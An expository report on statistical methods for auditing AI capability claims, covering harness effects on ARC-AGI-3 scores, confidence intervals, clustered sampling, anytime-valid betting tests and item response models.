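# Statistical methods for auditing claims about what AI systems can do

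## What a capability claim says and what an audit must show

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system reaches, or fails to reach, a stated level on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Developers publish such claims when they release a system, and customers, investors and regulators act on them. An audit is an independent test of whether the evidence supports the claim. Other industries have long had such checks. American carmakers, for example, publish fuel-economy figures, and the Environmental Protection Agency checks them. Cen and Alur use this parallel in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* to explain that AI audits serve mainly to verify developers' statements that would otherwise go untested.

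This report calls the AI under audit the "system" and uses "model" to mean a statistician's set of assumptions about how data arise. Statisticians disagree about how far an auditor should rely on a model.

Capability claims tend to go beyond what the tests behind them support. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of GPQA, a respected benchmark (a fixed set of tasks, here science questions, with a scoring rule). People often cite GPQA scores to support much broader claims about reasoning. The brief recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

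### The parts of a claim

To be auditable, the claim "the system solves at least 80% of the tasks in this pool" must specify the system, the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring rule. The system needs a precise description because a developer may sell one trained network with six settings for how long it reasons, and may replace the network a month later. The pool has to be a definite collection that an auditor could draw from, such as "these 5,000 bug reports" rather than "coding tasks". Elicitation means the prompts, tools, budget and surrounding software that bring out the system's performance. The threshold needs a scoring rule because succeeding on 80% of attempts differs from solving 80% of tasks at least once in several attempts.

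The claim must also specify what kind of quantity the 80% describes. An average over the pool is the easiest to test but the least reassuring. A system that always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest has an average of 80%, but it is useless to a buyer whose work falls entirely in the remaining fifth. A worst-case claim would rule this out by setting a minimum success rate for every task, or every kind of task. An auditor would then have to search for the tasks where the system does worst, since a random sample may well miss them.

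A claim about an underlying ability goes further still. Stanford HAI separates a criterion, which one can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which one can't (such as intelligence). High arithmetic accuracy is good evidence that a system will serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the analyst infers from several measurements. If benchmarks of mathematical reasoning all measure the same ability, their scores should agree with each other, and agree less with scores on benchmarks of other abilities.

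Published practice is weak on these points. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that presented benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of whatever tasks were easy to get. As a result, readers often can't tell whether a reported difference between systems is noise. The review may miss benchmarks that industry labs release without peer review, so it is a poor guide to what those labs do.

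### One system, one day, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On 3 September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship system. Both scores came from the same set of games but with different harnesses. A harness is the software between the system and the task, and it controls, among other things, what the system remembers from one request to the next.

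ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness with a minimal interface, identical for all providers, in which the system carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the system's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra's scores at each setting for reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
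|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the threshold for these figures is 80%, Astra misses it at every level of reasoning effort under the Standard harness and clears it at every level, including none, under the Provider Adapter. More games or more attempts would not have reconciled the two verdicts. The effort setting also matters, but more effort does not always raise the score. On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which an auditor who tested only the upper settings would be unlikely to guess.

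The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize treats one as a test of how systems compare under a neutral interface, and the other as a test of how well a system performs with the features its provider designed for it. OpenAI had argued for the provider's own settings in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores of an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness, which discarded the system's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims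 GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The result depended on the choice of tasks as much as on the harness. Claude Opus 5 is a less extreme example. It nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record to 30.2%, but on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, it improved on its predecessor by much less and statistically tied two rivals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anyone who took the ARC-AGI-3 result as a measure of general puzzle-solving would have overestimated the gain.

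People also quote scores without the conditions under which they were measured. OpenAI stated in its launch post that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, in a sentence that names no harness. The press compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW corrected its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous jump.

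*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, defines the score for a completed level as the square of the system's action efficiency relative to a human baseline, so the benchmark's percentages are not success rates. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1% for the level. A system that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 63% overall, but so might a system that played at human efficiency and failed more than a third of the levels. A claim that a system "solves" some share of the games therefore needs data other than these scores.

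### What the auditor does not know

Auditors typically get limited access to the systems they test. The most limited useful kind is what Cen and Alur call black-box access, in which the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. It protects the developer's trade secrets, and the test remains usable when the developer changes how it trains the system. Black-box results reflect how a system behaves in the configuration the auditor queried, so Cen and Alur's claim that they reflect exactly how it would behave in practice looks too strong after the Astra case.

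The auditor therefore has no list of the system's abilities. She does not know whether "coding" is one ability or a dozen, or where the failures cluster. She also does not know whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, or whether a task that needs both fails if either is missing. Human intuition is of limited help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed results from 22 systems, and its *New Report* notes that on a version of GPQA, a question's difficulty for these systems was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer had given it.

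The same average score can result from different patterns of success and failure. The same NIST analysis contains two sets of questions on which a group of systems averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, the other of arguments to classify as valid or invalid. The systems' results on the table problems were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question than their results on the logical arguments, but varied more from question to question. Unmodelled structure is any regularity in success and failure that an auditor's statistical model leaves out, and the auditor cannot know beforehand how much of it there is.

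### Breiman's two cultures and a third position

Statisticians argued about how to study black boxes well before anyone audited frontier AI. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that takes input variables x and produces responses y, and he distinguished two cultures of modelling it. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of all statisticians, assume a probabilistic form for the inside of the box, such as a logistic regression. They estimate its parameters from the data and check the result with goodness-of-fit tests. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as complex and unknown. They look for any function f(x) that predicts y well, and they judge it by its accuracy on data not used to fit it.

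Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only to the extent that the model resembles it. Standard checks rarely reveal a bad model. When he simulated a seven-dimensional regression problem with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, the usual tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Many different models also often fit about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and several of the resulting equations may come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear important. An auditor could similarly have two models of a system's abilities that fit her results equally well but lead to different conclusions about what the system can do.

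In a comment printed with the article, David Cox answered that prediction often concerns conditions quite unlike those behind the data. His example was forecasting how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors cut the use of X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage in his rejoinder and agreed with it, but he did not accept the formal model as the normal starting point for every problem.

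Bradley Efron cautioned that flexible algorithms depend on biased estimation, for which statisticians have little theory, and that researchers can easily make a new method look better than an old one by choosing favourable examples. He also remarked that estimation is already a form of prediction. When drug A beats drug B in 20 patients, the question is whether it would do so in all possible patients. An auditor who tests a system on 200 tasks must likewise ask whether the result would hold across the whole pool of tasks.

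Twenty years on, the division looks less clear. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the Rashomon effect but uses it to argue against Breiman's belief that accurate predictors have to be complicated. If many models fit a noisy problem equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. She restricts the argument to problems where the outcome is random given the inputs. Audits fit that description only in part, since a system may succeed every time on one task and only sometimes on another. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, emphasizes that equally accurate predictors can process the same information in substantially different ways. They may therefore disagree on new tasks. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, objects that checking a predictor on held-out data assumes that future cases are statistically equivalent to the test cases, which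 is often reasonable in business or technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science.

Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, offers the most useful revision for auditors. He puts both of Breiman's cultures in one group because he sees elaborate regressions and forests of decision trees as two ways to fit as much of the data as possible. The other group is analysts who accept that no model will be correct and choose a simple estimate that is reliable even so.

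Random sampling belongs with the simple estimates, outside the cultures of both data modelling and algorithmic modelling. An auditor who draws tasks from a pool by lottery neither assumes anything about how the system produces its answers, as a data modeller would, nor uses a function to predict success on a given task, as an algorithmic modeller would. The probability in her calculation comes from the lottery. Kass counts actual random sampling among the few real situations in which a chance mechanism exists, and says that in other situations the analyst takes a leap of faith.

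An auditor can take one of three approaches. She can sample tasks at random without modeling the system, which lets her judge its average performance on the task pool but supports no secure conclusions about tasks outside it. She can use an explicit model of ability and difficulty, which may let her test fewer tasks or draw conclusions about an ability, as long as the model's assumptions hold. Or she can use a program trained on past results to forecast success on each task, which depends on the new tasks resembling the old ones.

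### Which accuracy, and what blurs it

A percentage can stand for two quantities that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, are careful to separate. Benchmark accuracy is expected success on the particular tasks in the test. Generalized accuracy is expected success over the wider pool that those tasks stand for. Write pᵢ for the probability that the system succeeds on task i under the stated conditions. Then:

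- benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, over the n tasks in the test
- generalized accuracy = the average of pᵢ over all the tasks in the pool

The same observed percentage can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. With enough attempts at the same tasks, the estimate can get as close to benchmark accuracy as an auditor wants, but repeated attempts don't reduce the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from which tasks were drawn. Two systems may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out. An audit's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, must match the claim, and a claim about a pool of tasks concerns generalized accuracy. Convenience sampling undermines an audit of such a claim because tasks chosen for convenience don't represent any pool that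 an auditor can identify.

Measurement error can then make the observed percentage differ from the true quantity. A task may be faulty, with a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or test code that rejects correct solutions. The grader, which may be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI system, can mark an attempt wrongly even when the task is sound, and an auditor can correct for this only if she knows roughly how often it happens. The system may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Poor elicitation can hide what the system is able to do, as the discarded reasoning did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many claims depend on differences of a few percentage points, and according to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that results on most evaluations vary by that much depending on the version of the system, the software around it and the run.

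### An audit of an 80% claim

Suppose a developer claims that its system solves at least 80% of the tasks in a defined pool. The auditor fixes the version, the harness and the budget, and the two sides agree that the claim refers to the average success rate per attempt over the whole pool. She draws 200 tasks at random and runs the system 4 times on each. Of the 800 attempts, 664 succeed, which is 83%.

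An observed success rate of 83% is above 80%, but a system with a true rate somewhat below 80% might have scored the same by chance, depending on which tasks were sampled. The usual way to judge this is with a confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the data. The verdict also depends on the burden of proof, and Cen and Alur liken the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. An auditor who presumes the claim false needs evidence strong enough to rule out rates below 80%. If she presumes it true, 83% passes without further argument, and so would 78% in a small enough sample.

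The 800 attempts, four at each of 200 tasks, may provide as few as 200 independent observations about the pool. An 83% success rate could mean that the system solves 166 tasks on all four attempts and fails the other 34 every time. In that case, the second, third and fourth attempts at a task add no information about the pool, and the auditor has 200 observations. The same rate could also mean that the system has an 83% chance of success on every attempt at every task, independent of the other attempts. It would then solve only about 95 tasks on all four attempts and fail hardly any on all four, and the auditor would have 800 observations.

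## Random sampling with no model of the system

An auditor can use 800 attempts at 200 tasks to estimate a system's average probability of success across a larger pool without any theory of the system, provided that she drew the tasks at random. The probabilities may follow any pattern, such as being high for Python and low for Fortran, or depending on some feature of the tasks that nobody has thought of. If every task in the pool has the same chance of being drawn, the average probability for the drawn tasks is an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole pool, meaning that over many random draws it would be neither too high nor too low on average. Pollsters use the same fact to estimate how a country will vote without knowing why anyone votes as they do.

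Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) state in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that when test tasks are drawn independently from a single distribution, the validity of the estimate depends only on the sampling. Structure the auditor hasn't modelled therefore can't bias her estimate. It can make the estimate less precise, but she can measure the loss of precision from the results.

The guarantee covers only averages. Wu and his co-authors also prove that black-box testing can't, in general, certify that a system is right on every task, because all its errors may be on tasks that were never tested. If a system fails on 10 tasks in a pool of 5,000, a random sample of 200 will miss all 10 about two-thirds of the time.

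### The variance of an average score

The precision of the estimate depends on its variance, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits into two parts. Let the system make K attempts at each of n tasks, and let the score on a task be the share of attempts that succeed. That score equals the task's true success probability pᵢ plus some luck. The luck averages out to zero on every task, so it is uncorrelated with pᵢ, and the two variances simply add. A single attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging K independent attempts divides this by K. Averaging over n tasks then divides everything by n:

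variance of the mean = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × K)

The between-task variance is the variance of pᵢ across the pool, and the within-task variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

In the audit of the 80% claim, suppose the between-task variance is 0.08 and the within-task variance is 0.0611. (Their sum, 0.1411, is the variance of one attempt at one randomly chosen task, 0.83 × 0.17.) The variance of the mean is then 0.08/200 + 0.0611/800 = 0.000476, and the standard error is its square root, 0.0218. A one-sided 95% lower limit lies 1.645 standard errors below the observed rate and exceeds the true rate in only about 5% of audits. Here the limit is 0.83 − 1.645 × 0.0218 = 0.794. The auditor can't rule out a true rate just below 80%, so she has not established the claim about the pool.

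If the claim were only about the 200 tested tasks, the choice of tasks would contribute no uncertainty and the first term would drop out. The standard error would be 0.0087, the lower limit would be 0.816, and the claim would hold. An analyst who mistook the 800 attempts for 800 independent tasks would get a standard error of 0.0133 and a lower limit of 0.808, and would wrongly accept the claim about the pool.

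More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't be enough to support the claim. Even with a million attempts at each of the 200 tasks, the standard error would stay at 0.02 and the limit at 0.797. Adding new tasks helps far more. At the same observed rate of 83%, about 430 tasks with one attempt each would put the limit above 80%, with roughly half the original number of attempts. However, a system whose true rate is 83% would still score below 83%, and so fail, about half the time. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 970 tasks. Miller recommends a similar number, at least 1,000 questions, for the different problem of detecting a three-point difference between two systems on a benchmark.

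The formula assumes a very large pool. When the pool is small, the tested tasks make up much of it, so the auditor multiplies the between-task term by 1 − n/N, where N is the number of tasks in the pool. With a pool of 400, the standard error falls to 0.0166 and the limit rises to 0.803, which is enough. If she tests the whole pool, the term becomes zero and generalized accuracy equals benchmark accuracy.

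In practice she doesn't need to know the two variances beforehand. The standard deviation of the 200 task scores, divided by √200, already includes both parts. NIST confirms that this simple calculation gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. (Its mixed models narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy further, at the price of more assumptions.)

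### Variation from run to run

The within-task term comes from variation between runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. The same system frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among systems released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability, which included consistency across runs, improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks.

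An auditor who makes one attempt per task still gets a valid confidence interval, because the scores already include the variation between runs. However, she can't tell how much of the spread in scores comes from that variation. Repeated attempts are useful mainly because they show whether the system always fails on the same tasks or its failures vary from run to run. If it always fails on the same tasks, a developer can fix those failures, or a customer can avoid using the system for those tasks.

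Miller advises against reducing the variation between runs by lowering the system's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. In one of his examples, the success probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, every task becomes either a certain success or a certain failure. This removes the variation between runs but triples the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the tasks can't reduce it. In another example, the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4, so the auditor would no longer be measuring the system as customers use it.

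### Tasks that come in groups

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor draws tasks one at a time. Many benchmarks contain families of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs in one code repository. If she draws whole families, the system tends to succeed or fail on related tasks together, so each adds less information than an independently drawn task would. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error. For every pair of tasks in the same family, it adds the product of their deviations from the mean score to the variance. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's systems was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without the correction.

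Survey statisticians plan with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per family and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two tasks in the same family. If the 200 tasks in the running example had come as 40 families of five, with a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 1.8, the standard error would rise to 0.0293, and the lower limit would drop to 0.782.

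The effect of drawing many problems from the same source differs greatly between benchmarks. Qiu (2026) measured it in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by repeatedly drawing test sets from existing results. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each of its grade-school maths templates. For one small open system, a score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but with ten variants from each of ten templates it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so the share of draws in which it contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 Python repositories, Qiu used the results of 129 publicly submitted systems and found much weaker correlation between tasks from the same repository. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as precise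 a score as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

The textbook design effect also underestimated the loss of precision on GSM-Symbolic by 13–21%. Qiu attributes this to the comparison set, whose 100 templates were a substantial share of the finite pool available, so its scores varied less than the textbook formula predicts. When he accounted for the actual sampling plan, his predictions came within a few percent of the measured values.

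Drawing by repository also causes bias. If the auditor picks repositories with equal probability, tasks in small and large repositories have different chances of selection, and repositories with too few tasks can't be selected. In Qiu's data, this made the average score 3 to 4 points too low. Weighting can correct for unequal chances, but it can't make up for tasks that were impossible to select. If the auditor has a complete list of tasks, it is safest to draw individual tasks from it. Families within the list then don't undermine a claim about the list, though they matter again if the claim extends to repositories that aren't on it.

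### Small samples

Using 1.645 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Miller's intervals depend on this theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many tests of advanced systems have only tens of tasks. If a system gets all 20 tasks on a test right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Less extreme results are affected too. In their simulations of systems with true rates anywhere between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals from 100 tasks contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

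The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoids the bell curve. The auditor takes each candidate rate in turn and calculates how often a system with that rate would do at least as well as the one she tested. Her lower limit is the rate at which this probability reaches 5%. Suppose a system succeeds on 19 of 20 randomly drawn tasks, with one attempt at each. A system with a true rate of exactly 80% would get 19 or more right 6.9% of the time, so 80% remains possible. Other methods give different limits for the same result:

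| Method | One-sided 95% lower limit for 19 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.870 |
| Wilson score interval | 0.804 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.793 |
| Exact binomial | 0.784 |

The auditor would comfortably pass an 80% claim using the normal approximation but reject it using the exact method. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval (a better approximation, from 1927) or the Bayesian one, because exact intervals are on average wider than they need to be. For an audit that presumes the claim false, the exact method seems the better choice, since it guarantees that a system at or below the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. The choice matters much less in larger samples. With 166 successes in 200 single attempts, the normal approximation gives a lower limit of 0.786 and the exact method gives 0.780.

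The exact binomial method needs independent results that are either success or failure, so it doesn't fit an average over four attempts per task, or tasks grouped into families. Bowyer and colleagues simulated families of tasks and found that in small samples even Miller's clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model of how families differ did well. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model, but Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation even when the prior assumptions were wrong. A handful of families gives little information about how families vary, so an auditor who wants to assume no model has little basis for an interval.

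### Looking at the results before deciding to stop

An auditor who gets a lower limit of 0.794 will want to draw another hundred tasks and recalculate. With the methods above, this is valid only if she planned the second calculation and adjusted for it. Each recalculation gives a false claim another chance to pass by luck, and if she kept adding tasks and recalculating indefinitely, a system with a true rate of exactly 80% would be certain to pass eventually.

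Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, develop a method that stays valid however often she looks. She bets imaginary money against the hypothesis that the average is 80% or less:

1. She starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before each task she fixes the size of her bet, using anything she has seen so far. Suppose she picks a bet that suits a system with a true rate of 83%.
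3. She draws a task at random and runs the system. A success multiplies her money by 0.83/0.80 = 1.0375, and a failure multiplies it by 0.17/0.20 = 0.85.
4. If her money ever reaches 20, she stops and declares the claim established.

At a true rate of exactly 80%, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 1.0375 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 1, so the game is fair. At lower rates she loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a player in such a game has at most a 1/20 chance of ever multiplying her stake by 20. For an error rate α, the target multiple is 1/α. The bound covers the whole game, so she can check her money after every task and stop or continue for any reason.

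The same game works for a task score s between 0 and 1, such as three successes in four attempts. The multiplier becomes 1 + λ(s − 0.8), where λ is the size of the bet and can range from 0 to 1.25. (The bet above has λ = 0.1875.) To get an interval instead of a verdict, the auditor plays one game against each possible average and keeps every value whose game hasn't reached 1/α. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adapt the payoffs to sampling without replacement from a finite list of tasks. Their method doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, even in small samples, so it suits averages over several attempts.

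An auditor who is free to stop at any time needs more evidence to reach a conclusion. After 166 successes and 34 failures, she would have only about 1.8 in betting money. If the true rate is 83%, she should expect to need around 1,000 tasks to reach 20. She can finish sooner with a clearly better system. If the true rate is 95% and she chooses her bet for that rate, she needs 30 to 40 tasks on average.

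In these games the tasks are still drawn at random. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use betting for an auditor who chooses which groups of tasks to test. They point out that she can't test average performance this way, because she deliberately seeks out hard cases, but she can test whether every sizeable group of tasks meets a minimum success rate. She picks a group she suspects, draws a task from it at random, and wins money when the system fails. If every group meets the minimum, no strategy for choosing groups makes money on average, so if her money reaches 1/α, that is good evidence that some group falls short.

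One experiment audited a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotators' 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. When the minimum was set at 83%, an automated auditor that wasn't told the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. Across the experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

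A search that finds no failing group is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues add a second bet, against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget. If the auditor wins this bet, the system has passed that particular audit. In simulations where they planted a weakness in chemistry, auditors with rigid sampling plans often passed the faulty system because they searched badly, even though the statistics were correct.

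### What the method requires

The auditor needs a pool she can draw from. A complete list is ideal, but a stream, such as next month's customer requests, also works if she can select requests at random as they arrive. To audit a claim about several settings, she needs a sample that covers each of them.

The developer must not know which tasks the auditor will draw. If the system trained only on the 200 sampled tasks, its score overstates its success on the pool. If it trained on the whole pool, the sample still gives a correct estimate for the pool, but the pool may no longer represent the new tasks customers will bring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends keeping questions, answers or both private for this reason. An audit run through the developer's servers reveals the tasks to the developer, so the next audit should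 use a new draw.

NIST announced a programme of this kind, called AITE, in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers who volunteer submit their systems for tests on data they never see. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets, and NIST tests leading systems on them. The programme starts with systems that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST warned that results on its first few datasets shouldn't be taken to predict performance across all real-world uses. Keeping the data hidden prevents contamination, but it doesn't make a dataset assembled for convenience a random sample.

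Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the audit and for as long as anyone relies on the verdict. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, note that owners may update their systems strategically, which can undermine an audit's guarantees. An auditor can ask the developer to freeze a version, but with black-box access she can't see whether it has done so. She can still test for changes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes an anytime-valid test that compares a system's current outputs with those of an initial version. Under weak assumptions, the test limits false alarms and, given enough outputs, will detect a real change in the measured behaviour. After an alarm, the auditor should no longer rely on the old verdict, but she would need a new audit to find out whether the system still clears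 80%.

### When nobody ran a lottery

Critics can object that most benchmarks aren't random samples of anything. Miller responds by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. His confidence intervals then describe how much the score would vary over repeated draws from that population, but nobody made such draws or can check whether the tested tasks resemble the population. If a benchmark's makers favoured tasks with tidy answers, the score may be wrong by far more than its standard error, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't correct the error.

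An auditor can draw the random sample herself. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified can serve as the list to draw from, however they were chosen, and results on a random 200 of them support a claim about all 500. This answers the objection for any claim that names its pool of tasks, as the 80% claim does. Sampling can't settle whether anyone should care how a system does on those particular tasks.

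The reply doesn't help a reader who has only a published score and wants to know how well the system writes code in general. That reader has to assume something about how the benchmark's tasks relate to other coding tasks, which amounts to a model of the tasks, though not of the system. The standard error is still useful as a rough minimum of the uncertainty. If a claim fails even when the tasks are treated as a random sample, the reader has little reason to accept it given that they weren't sampled randomly.

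## Explicit models of ability and difficulty

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of how capability produces answers, so evaluators should state and defend their theory. They compare AI systems with a program that detects a rare disease. Everyone agrees on what that program is for, so evaluators know to measure how often it catches the disease and how often it raises a false alarm, but there is no such agreement about what a general-purpose system is for. One question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show which of them improved.

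On this view, an evaluator who reports a plain average also relies on a theory. Classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. It counts every task equally and assumes that the errors average out to zero whatever the test-taker's ability. Jo and Wilson hold that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because a change of wording, format or settings can push scores in one direction. Perrier (2025) likewise argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring procedures and scales evaluators choose.

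The argument is convincing for claims about an ability but weaker for claims about a pool of tasks. An auditor who samples tasks from the pool and reports the average score isn't using that score to measure anything else. Worse performance on reworded tasks would matter to her only if the claim covered other wordings. The argument applies in full once somebody takes a score of 80% on the pool to mean that the system is "good at coding".

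Jo and Wilson analysed the same answers in four ways to show how much the choice of theory matters. They tested seven open systems on eight kinds of task, with several wordings of each question. Plain averages and estimates of ability ranked the systems in much the same order, but one system with equal averages on two kinds of task had a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. The other two analyses broke performance down into skills. In the first, poor results on film recommendations could only lower a system's estimate for social reasoning. The second added a "world knowledge" skill that could also explain those failures, and its estimates for social reasoning were markedly higher. Jo and Wilson don't try to establish which theory is correct. They advise evaluators to repeat the analysis under several plausible theories and explain any disagreement, but an auditor still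 has to decide which result to base her verdict on.

### Item response models

Item response theory is a family of models in which success depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty. In the one-parameter model, the probability that a system succeeds on a task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 1 above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is 1 below, 27%. The difference θ − b is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

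The two-parameter model adds the task's discrimination, a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a task's discrimination a is large, nearly every system with an ability above the task's difficulty b solves it, and nearly every system below b fails. If a is close to zero, perhaps because the task's wording is ambiguous, the result gives little information about ability. In the one-parameter model, any two systems that solve the same number of tasks from the same set get the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, success on tasks with a larger a counts for more, so systems with equal scores can get different estimates.

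Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model of this family to public results from more than 3,000 systems. When they ranked systems by estimated ability instead of accuracy, 23–31% moved by more than ten places. Their model has a third parameter, a floor on the success rate, because weak systems get some tasks right for reasons unrelated to ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the same curve to place systems and entire benchmarks on a single scale. The evaluation organisation METR also uses this curve, but replaces difficulty with the time a task takes a skilled person.

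These models rest on four assumptions:

- One ability: a single number θ describes each system, and a task's difficulty is the same for every system.
- Independence given ability: once θ is known, success on one task says nothing about success on another. The chance of solving both is the product of the two separate chances.
- The logistic curve: success rises with ability along the S-shape in the formula.
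- The distribution of task effects: if the analyst wants to draw conclusions about untested tasks, she must assume how their difficulties are spread, usually in a bell curve.

These models are useful in practice because they let an auditor estimate ability from fewer tasks. A task is most informative about ability when the system has about an even chance of solving it, so an auditor who knows the difficulties can skip tasks that are far too easy or too hard. ATLAS, an adaptive test built by Li and colleagues, picks each new task this way. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it needed 41 of the 5,600 tasks to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where the systems range from about −3 to 3.

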